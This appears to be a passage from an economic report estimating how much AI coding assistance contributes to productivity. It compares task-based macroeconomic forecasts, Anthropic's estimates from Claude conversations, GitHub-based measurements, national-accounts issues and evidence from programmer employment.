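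These estimates come from simulations, and earlier predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Bick and colleagues tested several widely used scores of how much AI could help each occupation. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences between occupations in how many workers used AI. Clerical jobs had high scores but low use, which Bick and colleagues think may be because clerical workers have weaker technical skills and are held back by privacy and compliance rules.

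Training can fix weak skills, and Danish employers seem to have a large effect on whether workers try chatbots. In the 11 occupations, 93% of workers had tried chatbots at work if their employer encouraged it, provided a company chatbot and offered training, compared with 41% if the employer did none of these. Some of this gap probably exists because employers keen on chatbots hire workers who are too. Rules about patient records are harder to change than skills, and training staff doesn't remove them.

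Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that someone is accountable for. AI speeds up the second part, but people remain responsible for the other two. They argue that better models won't change this, because someone must still be accountable however capable the model is. If so, a lawyer who gets a draft in ten minutes still has to read it as carefully as before.

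But the argument applies to software too, where the increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in releases. It is a reason to expect modest gains everywhere, but only a weak reason to expect coding to stay ahead. For coding to stay ahead on this argument, deciding and delivering would have to make up more of the job in other professions than in programming. That is probably true of surgeons and judges, but much less obviously true of market researchers.

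The American survey gives some support to both sides. From late 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the hours saved by office support workers grew faster than those saved by computing workers, as we'd expect if other occupations were catching up. But computing's lead over management also grew, from 0.2 percentage points to 1.1, probably because coding agents improved so much. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp 2026) reports that frequent users across all jobs mainly save time on searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. Managers spend much of their day with other people, so their savings may level off sooner.

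Work that resembles coding, such as engineering design and data analysis, will probably close much of the gap within a few years. The files are digital, experts can test many of the results, and AI already does well on the engineering tasks in GDPval. Medical and legal work seems likely to take longer, because a licensed professional is responsible for the result however good the model is.

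## Adding up the time saved across the economy

Economists who estimate AI's effect on a whole economy usually multiply the saving on each kind of work by what that work costs, then add up the results. When Anthropic did this with conversations from Claude, software developers accounted for 19% of the total gain. Other reasonable inputs put coding's share between about 6% and 34%. The range is wide mainly because economists disagree about how much other work AI affects.

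### The rule behind most national estimates

The sum relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When the cost of one task falls, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the size of that fall times the task's share of GDP. Savings on several tasks simply add up:

productivity gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving on the task)

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose a country spends 3% of its GDP on writing code, and AI cuts the cost by 20%. The country can then produce the same output with 0.6% fewer resources and use the resources it saves for something else. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem to AI, and most later estimates follow its approach.

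Now suppose the same country spends 12% of its GDP on office paperwork, which AI makes 10% cheaper, and AI affects nothing else. Paperwork adds a gain of 1.2% of GDP, bringing the total to 1.8%. Coding provides a third of that total, though it is a fifth of the work that AI affects. If AI had made both kinds of work 10% cheaper, coding would have provided a fifth of the gain.

Let *a* be coding's share of spending on the affected work, and let *r* be the percentage saving on coding divided by the percentage saving on the rest of that work. Coding's share of the gain is then *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*). If the percentage savings are equal, *r* is 1 and coding's share of the gain is just *a*. An error that inflates every saving by the same proportion doesn't change *r*, so it doesn't change coding's share either.

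Computing workers account for roughly 9% of the hours saved by AI, based on the survey of working hours by Bick, Blandin and Deming. They make up about 4% of the workforce and save a little over twice the average share of their hours. Their share of the wage value of the time saved is higher, because computing jobs pay well above the average.

### What American coding work is worth

To apply the formula to coding, we need to know how much the US spends on coding labour. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, estimated this at between $637 billion and $1.06 trillion a year by combining wage statistics with surveys of the tasks people do in about 900 occupations. The estimate includes coding done by workers in any occupation.

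They then used public code on GitHub to estimate how much AI had raised coding output. To detect AI-written code, they trained a classifier on Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. Most of the human examples came from 2018, before capable models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description, so the two sets of code did much the same things. Given a random human function and a random AI function, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

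Daniotti et al. ran the classifier on 5 million functions from 31 million commits. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' Python functions, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India.

The researchers compared each developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less, after allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in the share of code written by AI from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for all of this gain, with 6.2% more commits. The newest GitHub users had AI write more of their code (37%, against 27% for the most experienced), but early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. In field trials by Cui and colleagues, by contrast, junior developers gained most.

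Multiplying 3.6% by the cost of coding labour gives $23 billion to $38 billion a year. The same team's earlier preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), gave a much lower figure. The table shows how the estimates in both versions depend on their inputs.

| Version and source of the gain | Rise in coding output | Cost of coding labour | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
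| Preprint, own data on commits | 2.4% | $400–600 billion | $9.6–14.4 billion |
| Preprint, commits and pull requests in other studies | 8.2% | $400–600 billion | $33–49 billion |
| Preprint, time saved in trials | about 16% | $400–600 billion | $64–96 billion |
| Published, own data, gains in Python only | 3.6% | 17% of the total below | $4–6 billion |
| Published, own data on commits | 3.6% | $637–1,063 billion | $23–38 billion |
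| Published, time saved in trials | 6.0–15.7% | $637–1,063 billion | $38–167 billion |

The main estimate grew about two and a half times between the two versions. The measured effect of AI on commits rose by half, and the estimated cost of coding labour rose by 59% at the low end and 77% at the high end. US spending on coding labour is therefore about as uncertain as AI's effect on coders.

The preprint's estimate of $64 billion to $96 billion is based on the average gain from three trials. It scales two of the gains down to the 30% of code that AI was writing, but uses the 26% gain from the field trials by Cui and colleagues in full. One argument for this is that developers in those trials used AI as much or as little as they liked. Scaling that gain too would have lowered the range to about $41 billion to $61 billion.

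The 3.6% probably understates AI's effect on commits. When the classifier mislabels a function, some of the apparent changes in a developer's AI use aren't real, which weakens the measured link between use and output. Daniotti et al. find that correcting for this raises their estimates substantially. Their data also end in 2024, before coding agents spread.

The 3.6% could easily be too high as a measure of value, though, because releases rose only a sixth as much as commits in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues. If that held here, the $23 billion to $38 billion would shrink to about $4 billion to $6 billion. For 2026, the evidence on agents suggested a rise of roughly 10% in finished software. Across all coding labour, that would be worth $64 billion to $106 billion a year if everyone who codes used agents as well as Microsoft's early adopters do.

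### One formula, two forecasts

AI mostly saves labour, so Acemoglu breaks the national sum into four numbers and multiplies them. They are the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using AI would pay, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the cost of the tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same four-part formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs:

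| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input explains the gap. Each of Aghion and Bunel's numbers is higher, and multiplying them compounds the differences.

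The share of work exposed to AI matters most. The 20% matches research based on whether a language model could save a lot of time on each task, while Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 23% comes from research on computer vision and is the share of suitable tasks for which AI was worth buying at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel expect computing to get about 22% cheaper every year, which would raise that share to roughly 50% within a decade.

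Coding affects the estimates through the third input. Acemoglu averaged the writing experiment by Noy and Zhang and the customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. He left out the trial in which freelancers built a web server with GitHub Copilot, because he considered the task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it, and also used a later, higher figure for customer support. They applied the resulting average, 40%, to all exposed work. Their predicted savings for accountants and clerks therefore rest partly on a result about programmers, and programmers are assumed to save no more than anyone else.

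Each forecast applies a single saving to all exposed work, so coding's share of the gain equals its share of that work. US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. The table assumes AI can affect all the coding labour that Daniotti et al. counted.

| | Acemoglu's inputs | Aghion and Bunel's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost of exposed tasks | $3.1 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| Total gain per year, once complete | $190 billion | $2.0 trillion |
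| Coding's part of the gain | $40–66 billion | $127–213 billion |
| Coding's share of the gain | 20–34% | 6–11% |

Coding is worth about three times as much money in the optimistic forecast, but its share of the total is only a third as large, because in that forecast AI helps with so many other tasks. If AI saved twice as much time per hour of coding as per hour of other work, which is close to computing workers' lead in the hours survey, coding's share would be 34% to 51% with Acemoglu's inputs and 12% to 19% with Aghion and Bunel's.

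More recent work hasn't narrowed the range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, The Anthropic Institute, 2026) uses similar inputs for three scenarios up to 2030, with TFP gains over six years of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and it treats management, professional, sales and office jobs as one group, so it gives no separate figure for coding.

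### Claude as a judge of time saved

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a separate time saving for each task instead of a single average, which makes it possible to estimate software developers' share of the total. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. For each one, it estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent, including reading and checking the answers. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and the median time saving was 84%. In one extreme case, teachers spent 11 minutes developing a curriculum that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours.

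Anthropic then weighted each O*NET task by its share of the occupation's working week, and each occupation by its share of the US wage bill, the total that employers pay in wages. Claude estimated the time shares. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as saving no time.

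Suppose an occupation accounts for 2% of all wages, and its workers spend a quarter of their time on one task, which AI cuts from an hour to 12 minutes. Anthropic measures the gain as the natural logarithm of the speed-up, which is 1.61 when a task becomes five times faster. Speeding up this task then adds 0.02 × 0.25 × 1.61, or about 0.8%, to output per hour across the economy.

Anthropic assumes AI will take ten years to reach everyone. Spread over that period, the gain across all tasks is 1.8% a year in labour productivity (output per hour worked) and about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity (TFP). Software developers contribute 19% of the gain, followed by general and operations managers (about 6%), market researchers and marketing specialists (5%), customer service representatives (4%) and secondary school teachers (3%).

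Software developers' 19% share of the gains, which is a share by occupation, implies a very large rise in their productivity. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years is about 18% in logarithms, and 19% of that is 3.4 points. Developers earn a little over 2% of US wages, so to contribute 3.4 points they would have to become about four times as productive across their whole jobs. By comparison, Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents merged 24% more pull requests. If Claude's estimates overstate time savings by the same proportion for every occupation, developers' share is still 19%. If the estimates overstate savings more for work that colleagues have to review afterwards, such as code, developers' true share is lower.

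Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. Rewording the question barely changed the answers. The harder check compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description. The rank correlation between its estimates and the real times was 0.44, where 1 would mean it had put the tasks in perfect order, and the developers' own forecasts scored 0.50. That is a good result given so little information, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. All the tasks were in software, so the check can't show whether Claude judges a lawyer's or a teacher's time equally well, which affects the estimate of coding's share.

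The estimates are also based only on what happens in the chat. If a marketing manager spends an hour rewriting Claude's draft in another program, Claude has to guess how long that took. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses Anthropic's ratio of time without AI to time with it for the staff transcripts described earlier, and treats the results only as an upper limit.

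### Allowing for failed tasks

The 2025 estimate counts the full time saved on a task whether or not Claude's answer was any good. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the estimate with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, and also had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded. Both samples again gave 1.8 percentage points a year before any adjustment.

Anthropic then multiplied each task's gain by its success rate. For example, if Claude made a task five times as fast but succeeded 60% of the time, the gain fell from 1.61 to 0.97. This lowered the total to 1.2 points a year on Claude.ai and 1.0 in the API, where Claude succeeded less often. API calls succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more.

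This adjustment changes coding's share only if success rates differ between coding and other work. If Claude succeeded on 60% of developers' work and 68% of everyone else's, developers' share would fall from 19% to 17%. Multiplying by the success rate may also overstate the time saved, because it counts a failed attempt as neither saving nor losing time, when someone loses time finding the fault.

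The choice of which tasks to count matters much more. The January estimate includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off Anthropic chose because it reproduces the 1.8 points from the first study. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would raise the total to roughly 5 points a year. Developers' main tasks are among the most common on Claude, so most of the additional gain would come from other occupations. If developers still contributed 0.34 points, their share would fall from 19% to about 7%.

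It isn't clear which cut-off is better. Fifteen conversations about pricing a restaurant menu show that AI can help with the task, but they are poor evidence that it will one day save time for everyone who does it. Leaving the task out, though, assumes that AI will never save any time on it.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. For large changes, adding up the savings from each task can overstate the total gain, because many tasks are useful only alongside others. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, a teacher who prepares lessons in half the time still spends as long in the classroom.

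Anthropic estimated the gain under different assumptions about how easily one task can replace another within a job. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain is the original 1.8 points. At 0.5, where slower tasks limit the gain from faster ones, it drops to 0.9 points with Claude.ai data and 0.7 with API data. Also accounting for failed tasks lowers these to 0.8 and 0.6. At 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

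The API figure changes more because API use is concentrated on fewer tasks, many of them in coding. Bottlenecks therefore probably reduce the gains from coding more than the gains from uses spread thinly across many jobs. This fits the finding that software releases rose only slightly after AI multiplied the amount of code programmers produced.

Bottlenecks also arise between coding and the rest of the economy. Suppose code takes 3% of national spending and its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks. If the cost of code falls to a fraction *c* of its old level, output is multiplied by 1 / (0.97 + 0.03√*c*)². Halving the cost raises output by 1.8%. Anthropic's method, which adds up in logarithms, gives a similar 2.1%. But it adds another 2.1% each time the cost halves again, without limit. Under the formula, free code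 would raise output by only about 6%.

For gains of the size economists usually forecast, the simple rule's error matters less than the choice of inputs. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the simple rule gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, and the exact solution gives 2.9%. That difference is much smaller than the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

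### Work that nobody did before

The sum weights each task by what people already spend on it, so a task that nobody did before has a weight of zero. For example, if a clinic uses AI to build a scheduling app for its staff that it could never have paid for before, the app adds nothing to the total. This omission probably lowers the estimate for coding more than for most other uses of AI, because agents let people without programming skills make software, whereas most people could already write an email. Such software may be worth little, but the sum doesn't measure its value.

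The sum also treats AI as a one-off saving. Jones and Tonetti argue that the main gain from automation comes after a firm switches a task from people to machines. The switch itself saves little, because firms make it when the two cost about the same. After that, the task gets cheaper as fast as machines improve, which they find has historically been at least three percentage points a year faster than workers do. If AI takes over more of coding than of other work, and models keep getting cheaper and better, the gain from coding would keep growing after a survey had measured current savings. Anthropic acknowledges that its 1.8-point estimate assumes models stay at their 2025 abilities.

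### Wages and the value of code

Every estimate here uses pay to measure the value of work. Pay is a reasonable measure for the last hour of work a firm buys, since the firm would stop hiring if an hour cost more than it brought in. It is a worse measure when AI adds a lot of code at once. Firms do the most useful projects first, so the extra code is likely to be worth less than the average.

Producing more code also lowers its price, which Daniotti et al. note would benefit buyers and cut sellers' earnings. Accounting for the lower price mostly changes the top of their $38 billion to $167 billion range and leaves the bottom almost unchanged. Wages can also understate the value of code, because a program may be worth far more to the firm that uses it than its programmers were paid to write it.

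If programmers spent most of their saved time on leisure, as the South Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh did, the sum would also include output that their employers never received.

### Data from one company

Anthropic's estimate is based on what people do with Claude, and Claude's users are unusually likely to be writing software. This affects which tasks are counted, because a task must appear often enough to be included. Debugging easily qualifies, while tasks in restaurants, construction and retail rarely appear. Once a task is counted, its weight depends on wages, not on how often it appears.

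Developers' share would probably be lower than 19% if the estimate used ChatGPT conversations, because these contain proportionally far more writing and everyday advice, so more non-coding tasks would pass the threshold. Including coding agents would raise the share. The 2025 sample came only from the Claude.ai chat product, so it missed Claude Code, where programmers were already handing over longer jobs.

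## What cheaper software adds to the rest of the economy

Programmers' pay may understate the value of code, because a program can help drivers, nurses and shop managers for years. Making and using software accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, but most of that growth came before generative AI could write much code. A rough calculation suggests that AI's help with coding added about 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth up to 2025, and that this could reach 0.3 points once other industries adopt the cheaper software.

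### Software as capital

Economists count software as capital, like a lorry or a warehouse, because a firm pays for it once and uses it for years. Suppose a delivery company pays programmers $100,000 for a route planner, and AI cuts the cost to $80,000. An estimate based on programmers' wages counts the $20,000 saved, but it leaves out the gain to a smaller delivery company for which a planner is worth $90,000. That company wouldn't have bought one for $100,000 but will for $80,000, and its drivers then deliver more parcels an hour.

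Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) separate these two gains in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. The production effect is the gain from software makers becoming more productive. It equals their productivity growth multiplied by their share of the economy. If industries that make up 6% of the economy gain 5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year, productivity growth in the whole economy rises by 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 points, even if no other industry changes how it works.

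The use effect comes from other workers having more software. It equals the growth in software per hour worked multiplied by the share of national income that owners earn from software. If that share is 7% and software per hour worked grows by 10%, output per hour rises by 0.7%.

The production effect leads to the use effect: when software costs less to make, it also costs less to buy, so firms buy more of it. Let *a* be the extra productivity growth in making software, *w* the software makers' share of the economy, *s* the share of national income that goes to owners of software, and *l* the share that goes to labour. The long-run gain in labour productivity growth is then *wa* + *sa*/*l*. If *w* and *s* are both 6%, *a* is 5 points and *l* is 60%, the gain is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8 points a year. The same 0.3-point gain in TFP would add only 0.5 points if it were spread evenly over all industries,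 so on these numbers, treating software like any other product misses more than a third of its effect.

Only part of the use effect is a net gain, because firms have to pay for the extra software. The smaller delivery company gets $90,000 of extra deliveries from its planner but keeps only $10,000 after paying for it. Labour productivity figures include the whole $90,000.

### Half of American productivity growth

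Bontadini and colleagues applied this method to official figures for American businesses outside farming.

| Average per year | 2012–17 | 2017–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 0.8% | 2.0% | +1.2 points |
| Software's contribution | 0.4 points | 1.0 points | +0.6 points |
| TFP growth | 0.4% | 0.9% | +0.5 points |

Software provided about half of the growth in the later period and about half of the acceleration. On these rounded figures, it also provided about half of the growth in the earlier period, so its contribution rose in proportion to total growth.

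In the later period, software industries produced 6.3% of output and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, which gives a production effect of 0.37 points. Software's share of income was 6.9%, and software per hour worked grew by nearly 10% a year, which gives a use effect of 0.67 points. The use effect is nearly twice as large, so counting only software makers' own efficiency would miss most of software's contribution.

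About a third of the use effect arises inside the software industries, where programmers use software to make more software. The rest, roughly 0.45 points a year, arises in other industries and is a bit more than a fifth of all labour productivity growth. This is probably the best available figure for how much software of every kind and age was adding to the rest of the American economy.

The figures depend on what counts as software production. The official category for software makers includes newspaper publishers and cloud companies but leaves out programmers at banks and retailers, even though about 20% of software investment is in software that firms write for themselves. Bontadini and colleagues think these errors roughly offset each other. They also count companies' research to develop software, including the computing used to train AI models. This research contributed nearly as much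 as finished programs did.

They expect AI to affect productivity sooner than steam did, mainly because software is a larger share of the economy. From 1760 to 1800, steam engines improved quickly, but producing them accounted for only about 0.2% of the British economy, so steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Software production is already about 4% of GDP in some countries. Steam engine production reached that share in the 1860s, about a century after the technology began.

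Cheaper software doesn't help every economy equally. Between 2015 and 2019, under a narrower definition that leaves out American software research, software added 0.47 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States and only about 0.2 in the European Union. Part of the gap arose because productivity grew much more slowly among Europe's software makers. But European firms also added software more slowly than American firms did, even though they can buy American software.

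### A pickup that began before generative AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to developments that came before generative AI spread.

The timing supports them. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT both launched in 2022, so generative AI was in wide use for only the last two of the seven years of growth in the table's later period, 2018 to 2024. To explain the whole 0.6-point rise in software's contribution, it would have had to raise that contribution by 2.1 points a year in 2023 and 2024, which is more than the entire economy's average productivity growth over the period.

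Bontadini and colleagues write that linking the acceleration to advances in AI would take more research. Their definition of AI also goes beyond chatbots and coding agents to include older machine learning, which companies were already using to forecast demand in the 2010s. Some of the software in their figures may owe its value to that older kind of AI, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. The half of productivity growth attributed to software therefore shows how important software is, but AI-written code can account for only a small part of it.

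Comparing industries gives a similar answer. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted American industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all the groups have stayed fairly steady, with no clear break when generative AI arrived. A widening gap between the groups could be an early sign of gains from AI, though the most exposed industries might also pull ahead for other reasons.

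In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that inflation-adjusted US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. He regards three years of data as only suggestive of a change.

Bessen's figures give a rough estimate of the production effect of AI coding. If AI caused all of the 2.1-point increase, and productivity in the software industries rose by the same amount, the economy gained 0.06 × 2.1, or about 0.13 points a year. The long-run formula adds a use effect of 0.21 points, for a total of about 0.34. Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations implies the same figure for software developers (19% of 1.8 points). The two calculations share almost no inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gain is roughly this size, but each could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

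The 0.13-point estimate may be too high because, according to Carollo and colleagues, companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A cook's ChatGPT subscription raises software output per developer even if no developer codes faster. But the estimate may be too low for 2026, because coding agents spread only in the last of the three years.

Productivity growth averages about 2% and varies from year to year, so a gain of 0.13 points is too small to stand out in national figures. The Federal Reserve evidence can therefore rule out a very large effect from AI coding so far, but it is consistent with either a small effect or none. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, a working paper by Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026), also studies the software engineering channel.

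The use effect is especially uncertain, because it grows only when people use the extra software. Releases have risen much less than code, and total use of new apps hasn't risen. Firms may also have to reorganise before new software helps them. A hospital that builds a better scheduling program gains little until its departments agree to share one calendar. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, draft of April 2026) reports estimates consistent with firms having invested too little in this kind of reorganisation so far.

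In their more optimistic 2025 forecast, AI raises annual labour productivity growth in the long run by as much as 1 percentage point in America and about 0.3 points in Europe. But the forecast assumes that AI will also improve design, marketing and scientific research, so coding would provide only part of the gain. The result depends heavily on how much faster AI improves than the average technology, which nobody knows yet.

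### What the national accounts miss

Statisticians value software that firms write for themselves at what it cost to produce, which can hide gains from AI. Suppose AI lets every programmer produce 10% more software in the same hours. The cost of in-house software hasn't changed, so statisticians record no gain for it. Because it makes up a fifth of software investment, the measured gain across all software is 8% instead of 10%.

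Coding agents make the problem worse because they replace some of the wages with payments to AI companies. Suppose a bank's programmers cost $10 million a year. With agents, the bank spends $8 million on programmers and $1 million on tokens, and gets 10% more software. If statisticians count only the wages, the bank's investment in software appears to fall by 20%. If they count the tokens too, it still appears to fall by 10%.

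National accounts generally treat pay-per-use cloud services and API calls as current spending, like electricity. Suppose a bank pays for an AI service that checks mortgage applications. In economic terms the bank is renting capital, but the accounts record that capital only at the company that owns it. The payment counts as an intermediate input, so it lowers the bank's measured contribution to GDP and raises the AI company's.

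These two errors roughly cancel out in the national total, but too much of the gain appears in the software industry and too little in the industries that use its products. The estimate that software adds 0.45 points to the rest of the economy may therefore be too low, and increasingly so as firms rent more of their software.

When a firm uses rented AI to build something that lasts, such as a new payment system written with a coding agent, treating the rental as current spending leaves some new software out of GDP entirely. Bontadini and colleagues argue in a 2026 draft that statisticians should count this spending as part of the firm's investment.

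The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts fixes part of the problem. Under the new rules, a software licence of a year or more counts as the user's asset even if the software runs in the cloud, and some long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware count as the user's investment. Neither provision covers pay-per-use access to AI models, which is how many companies pay for coding agents.

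Prices are also hard to measure. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Spending multiplied by about 2.4 each year and quality-adjusted output by about 21, so the price of a given amount of AI fell by almost 90% a year. If a price index missed that fall, statisticians would record output growth of about 140% a year instead of more than 2,000%.

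The adjustment measures how cheaply a model can reach a fixed level of performance. Someone who gets ten times as many answers for the same money won't find them all equally valuable, so AI didn't necessarily become 21 times as useful each year.

Ordinary software has a similar but milder problem. Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues think this may partly reflect new AI features. If a $20 office subscription rises to $25 after the company adds an AI assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the extra $5 is inflation and how much is a better product. The measured gain in output could be anywhere from zero, if they count it all as inflation, to 25%, if they count it all as quality.

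Most of these gaps make the gains from AI coding look smaller than they are, but the accounts leave out even more of what AI does elsewhere. They treat software as investment, whereas a better marketing plan, staff training or a reorganised warehouse mostly counts as current spending, even if the firm benefits for years. All intangible investment, including the kinds that official accounts leave out, is between 10% and 15% of GDP, against about 4% for software in some countries. If AI improves marketing plans as much as it improves code, the official figures will show only the gains in code. Fixing every gap would therefore raise the estimated value of coding but might well lower its share of the total.

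### Programmers' jobs as a check

Programmer employment gives a check that doesn't depend on measuring the value of software. If AI makes programmers more productive, their employment falls unless customers buy enough extra software to make up for it. Suppose each programmer produces 25% more. Employment rises by 12% if the lower cost leads customers to buy 40% more software, but falls by 12% if they buy only 10% more.

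According to Bessen, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Output per developer rose by about 19% from 2022 to 2025, so employment would have fallen by about 16% if demand for software had stayed the same. Bessen points out that better tools have been raising developers' output for decades, and that demand has always grown faster. He expects job losses only if customers run out of uses for software, as happened with cloth in the mid-20th century, or if companies can make software without people.

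The increase also fits with a use effect, because people are paying for the extra software. But demand was growing quickly long before AI, so the increase doesn't show how much of the extra demand came from AI making software cheaper.

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that employment of coders has grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 5.7 million workers in late 2022. This group grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

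Some of the slowdown came from weak growth in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. If a bank's staff grew by 2%, for example, the number of coders it employs would also grow by 2%. Since ChatGPT's release, actual growth has fallen behind this benchmark by about 3 percentage points a year more than it did before. After three years, that implies about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been.

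Crane and Soto warn against attributing the gap simply to AI. A change in American tax law made software development more expensive from 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Firms might also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace programmers, before it had made anyone more productive. The gap became clear only in mid-2024, which fits a gradual response to improving models. But about half of the estimates lose statistical significance when Crane and Soto widen or narrow the definition of a coder by a quarter. They found no break in coders' average pay.

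The record number of developers and the missing 500,000 jobs can both be true. Bessen counts software developers, while Crane and Soto also include web developers, database administrators, statisticians and others. Employment can also reach a record and still be below its earlier trend. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that job ads for software developers grew faster than ads for other occupations over the previous year, so the slowdown may be easing.

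Company-level data show little effect in either direction. At the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the rise in coding activity didn't fully carry over into finished software or changes in employment.

These employment figures make it unlikely that AI had raised programmers' productivity very greatly by early 2026. If AI had doubled each developer's output, demand for software would have had to more than double in about three years to support a record number of developers. Bessen estimates that software output has grown about 9.3% a year over the long run, or about 31% over three years. A productivity gain of 10% or 20% fits the employment figures much more easily.

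### Data centres are a separate effect

Building data centres for AI also affects GDP, but this effect is separate from any gain from using AI. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips. Investment adds $10 billion to GDP and imports subtract $7 billion, so GDP rises by $3 billion. This rise is the same whether the chips are used to write code, used to make pictures or left idle.

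*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) distinguishes investment in building data centres from the computing services the centres supply once they open. Construction is part of the cost of providing AI, so adding it to the hours that AI saves would count a cost as a benefit. Splitting the $3 billion between coding and other uses would not solve this, because it would show only which customers used the computers.

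The world spent about $180 billion on AI chips in 2025 and about $72 billion on AI software and services, according to rough estimates in a 2026 draft by Bontadini and colleagues. The gap suggests that much of the recent boom in AI construction depends on future demand. According to Carollo and colleagues, rising prices for software and for the memory chips that data centres need have pushed up American inflation, so people who never use AI pay some of the cost.

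Soto and colleagues estimated how much AI-related spending has added to American growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracting net imports of computing equipment. The contribution was meaningful from 2025 to early 2026, but in some quarters imports offset much of the investment. The software figure includes all business software, whether or not AI had any role in it, so it could rise because of faster programmers, higher prices or a new payroll system written without AI.

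Data centres can also raise measured labour productivity. A technology company that doubles its computing power has more capital per worker, so its output per hour may rise even if its programmers write no more code. Economists try to separate the effect of extra equipment from gains in efficiency, but Soto and colleagues warn that it is easy to credit gains from AI to the wrong one. If American productivity growth speeds up over the next few years, coding agents will be only one possible explanation.
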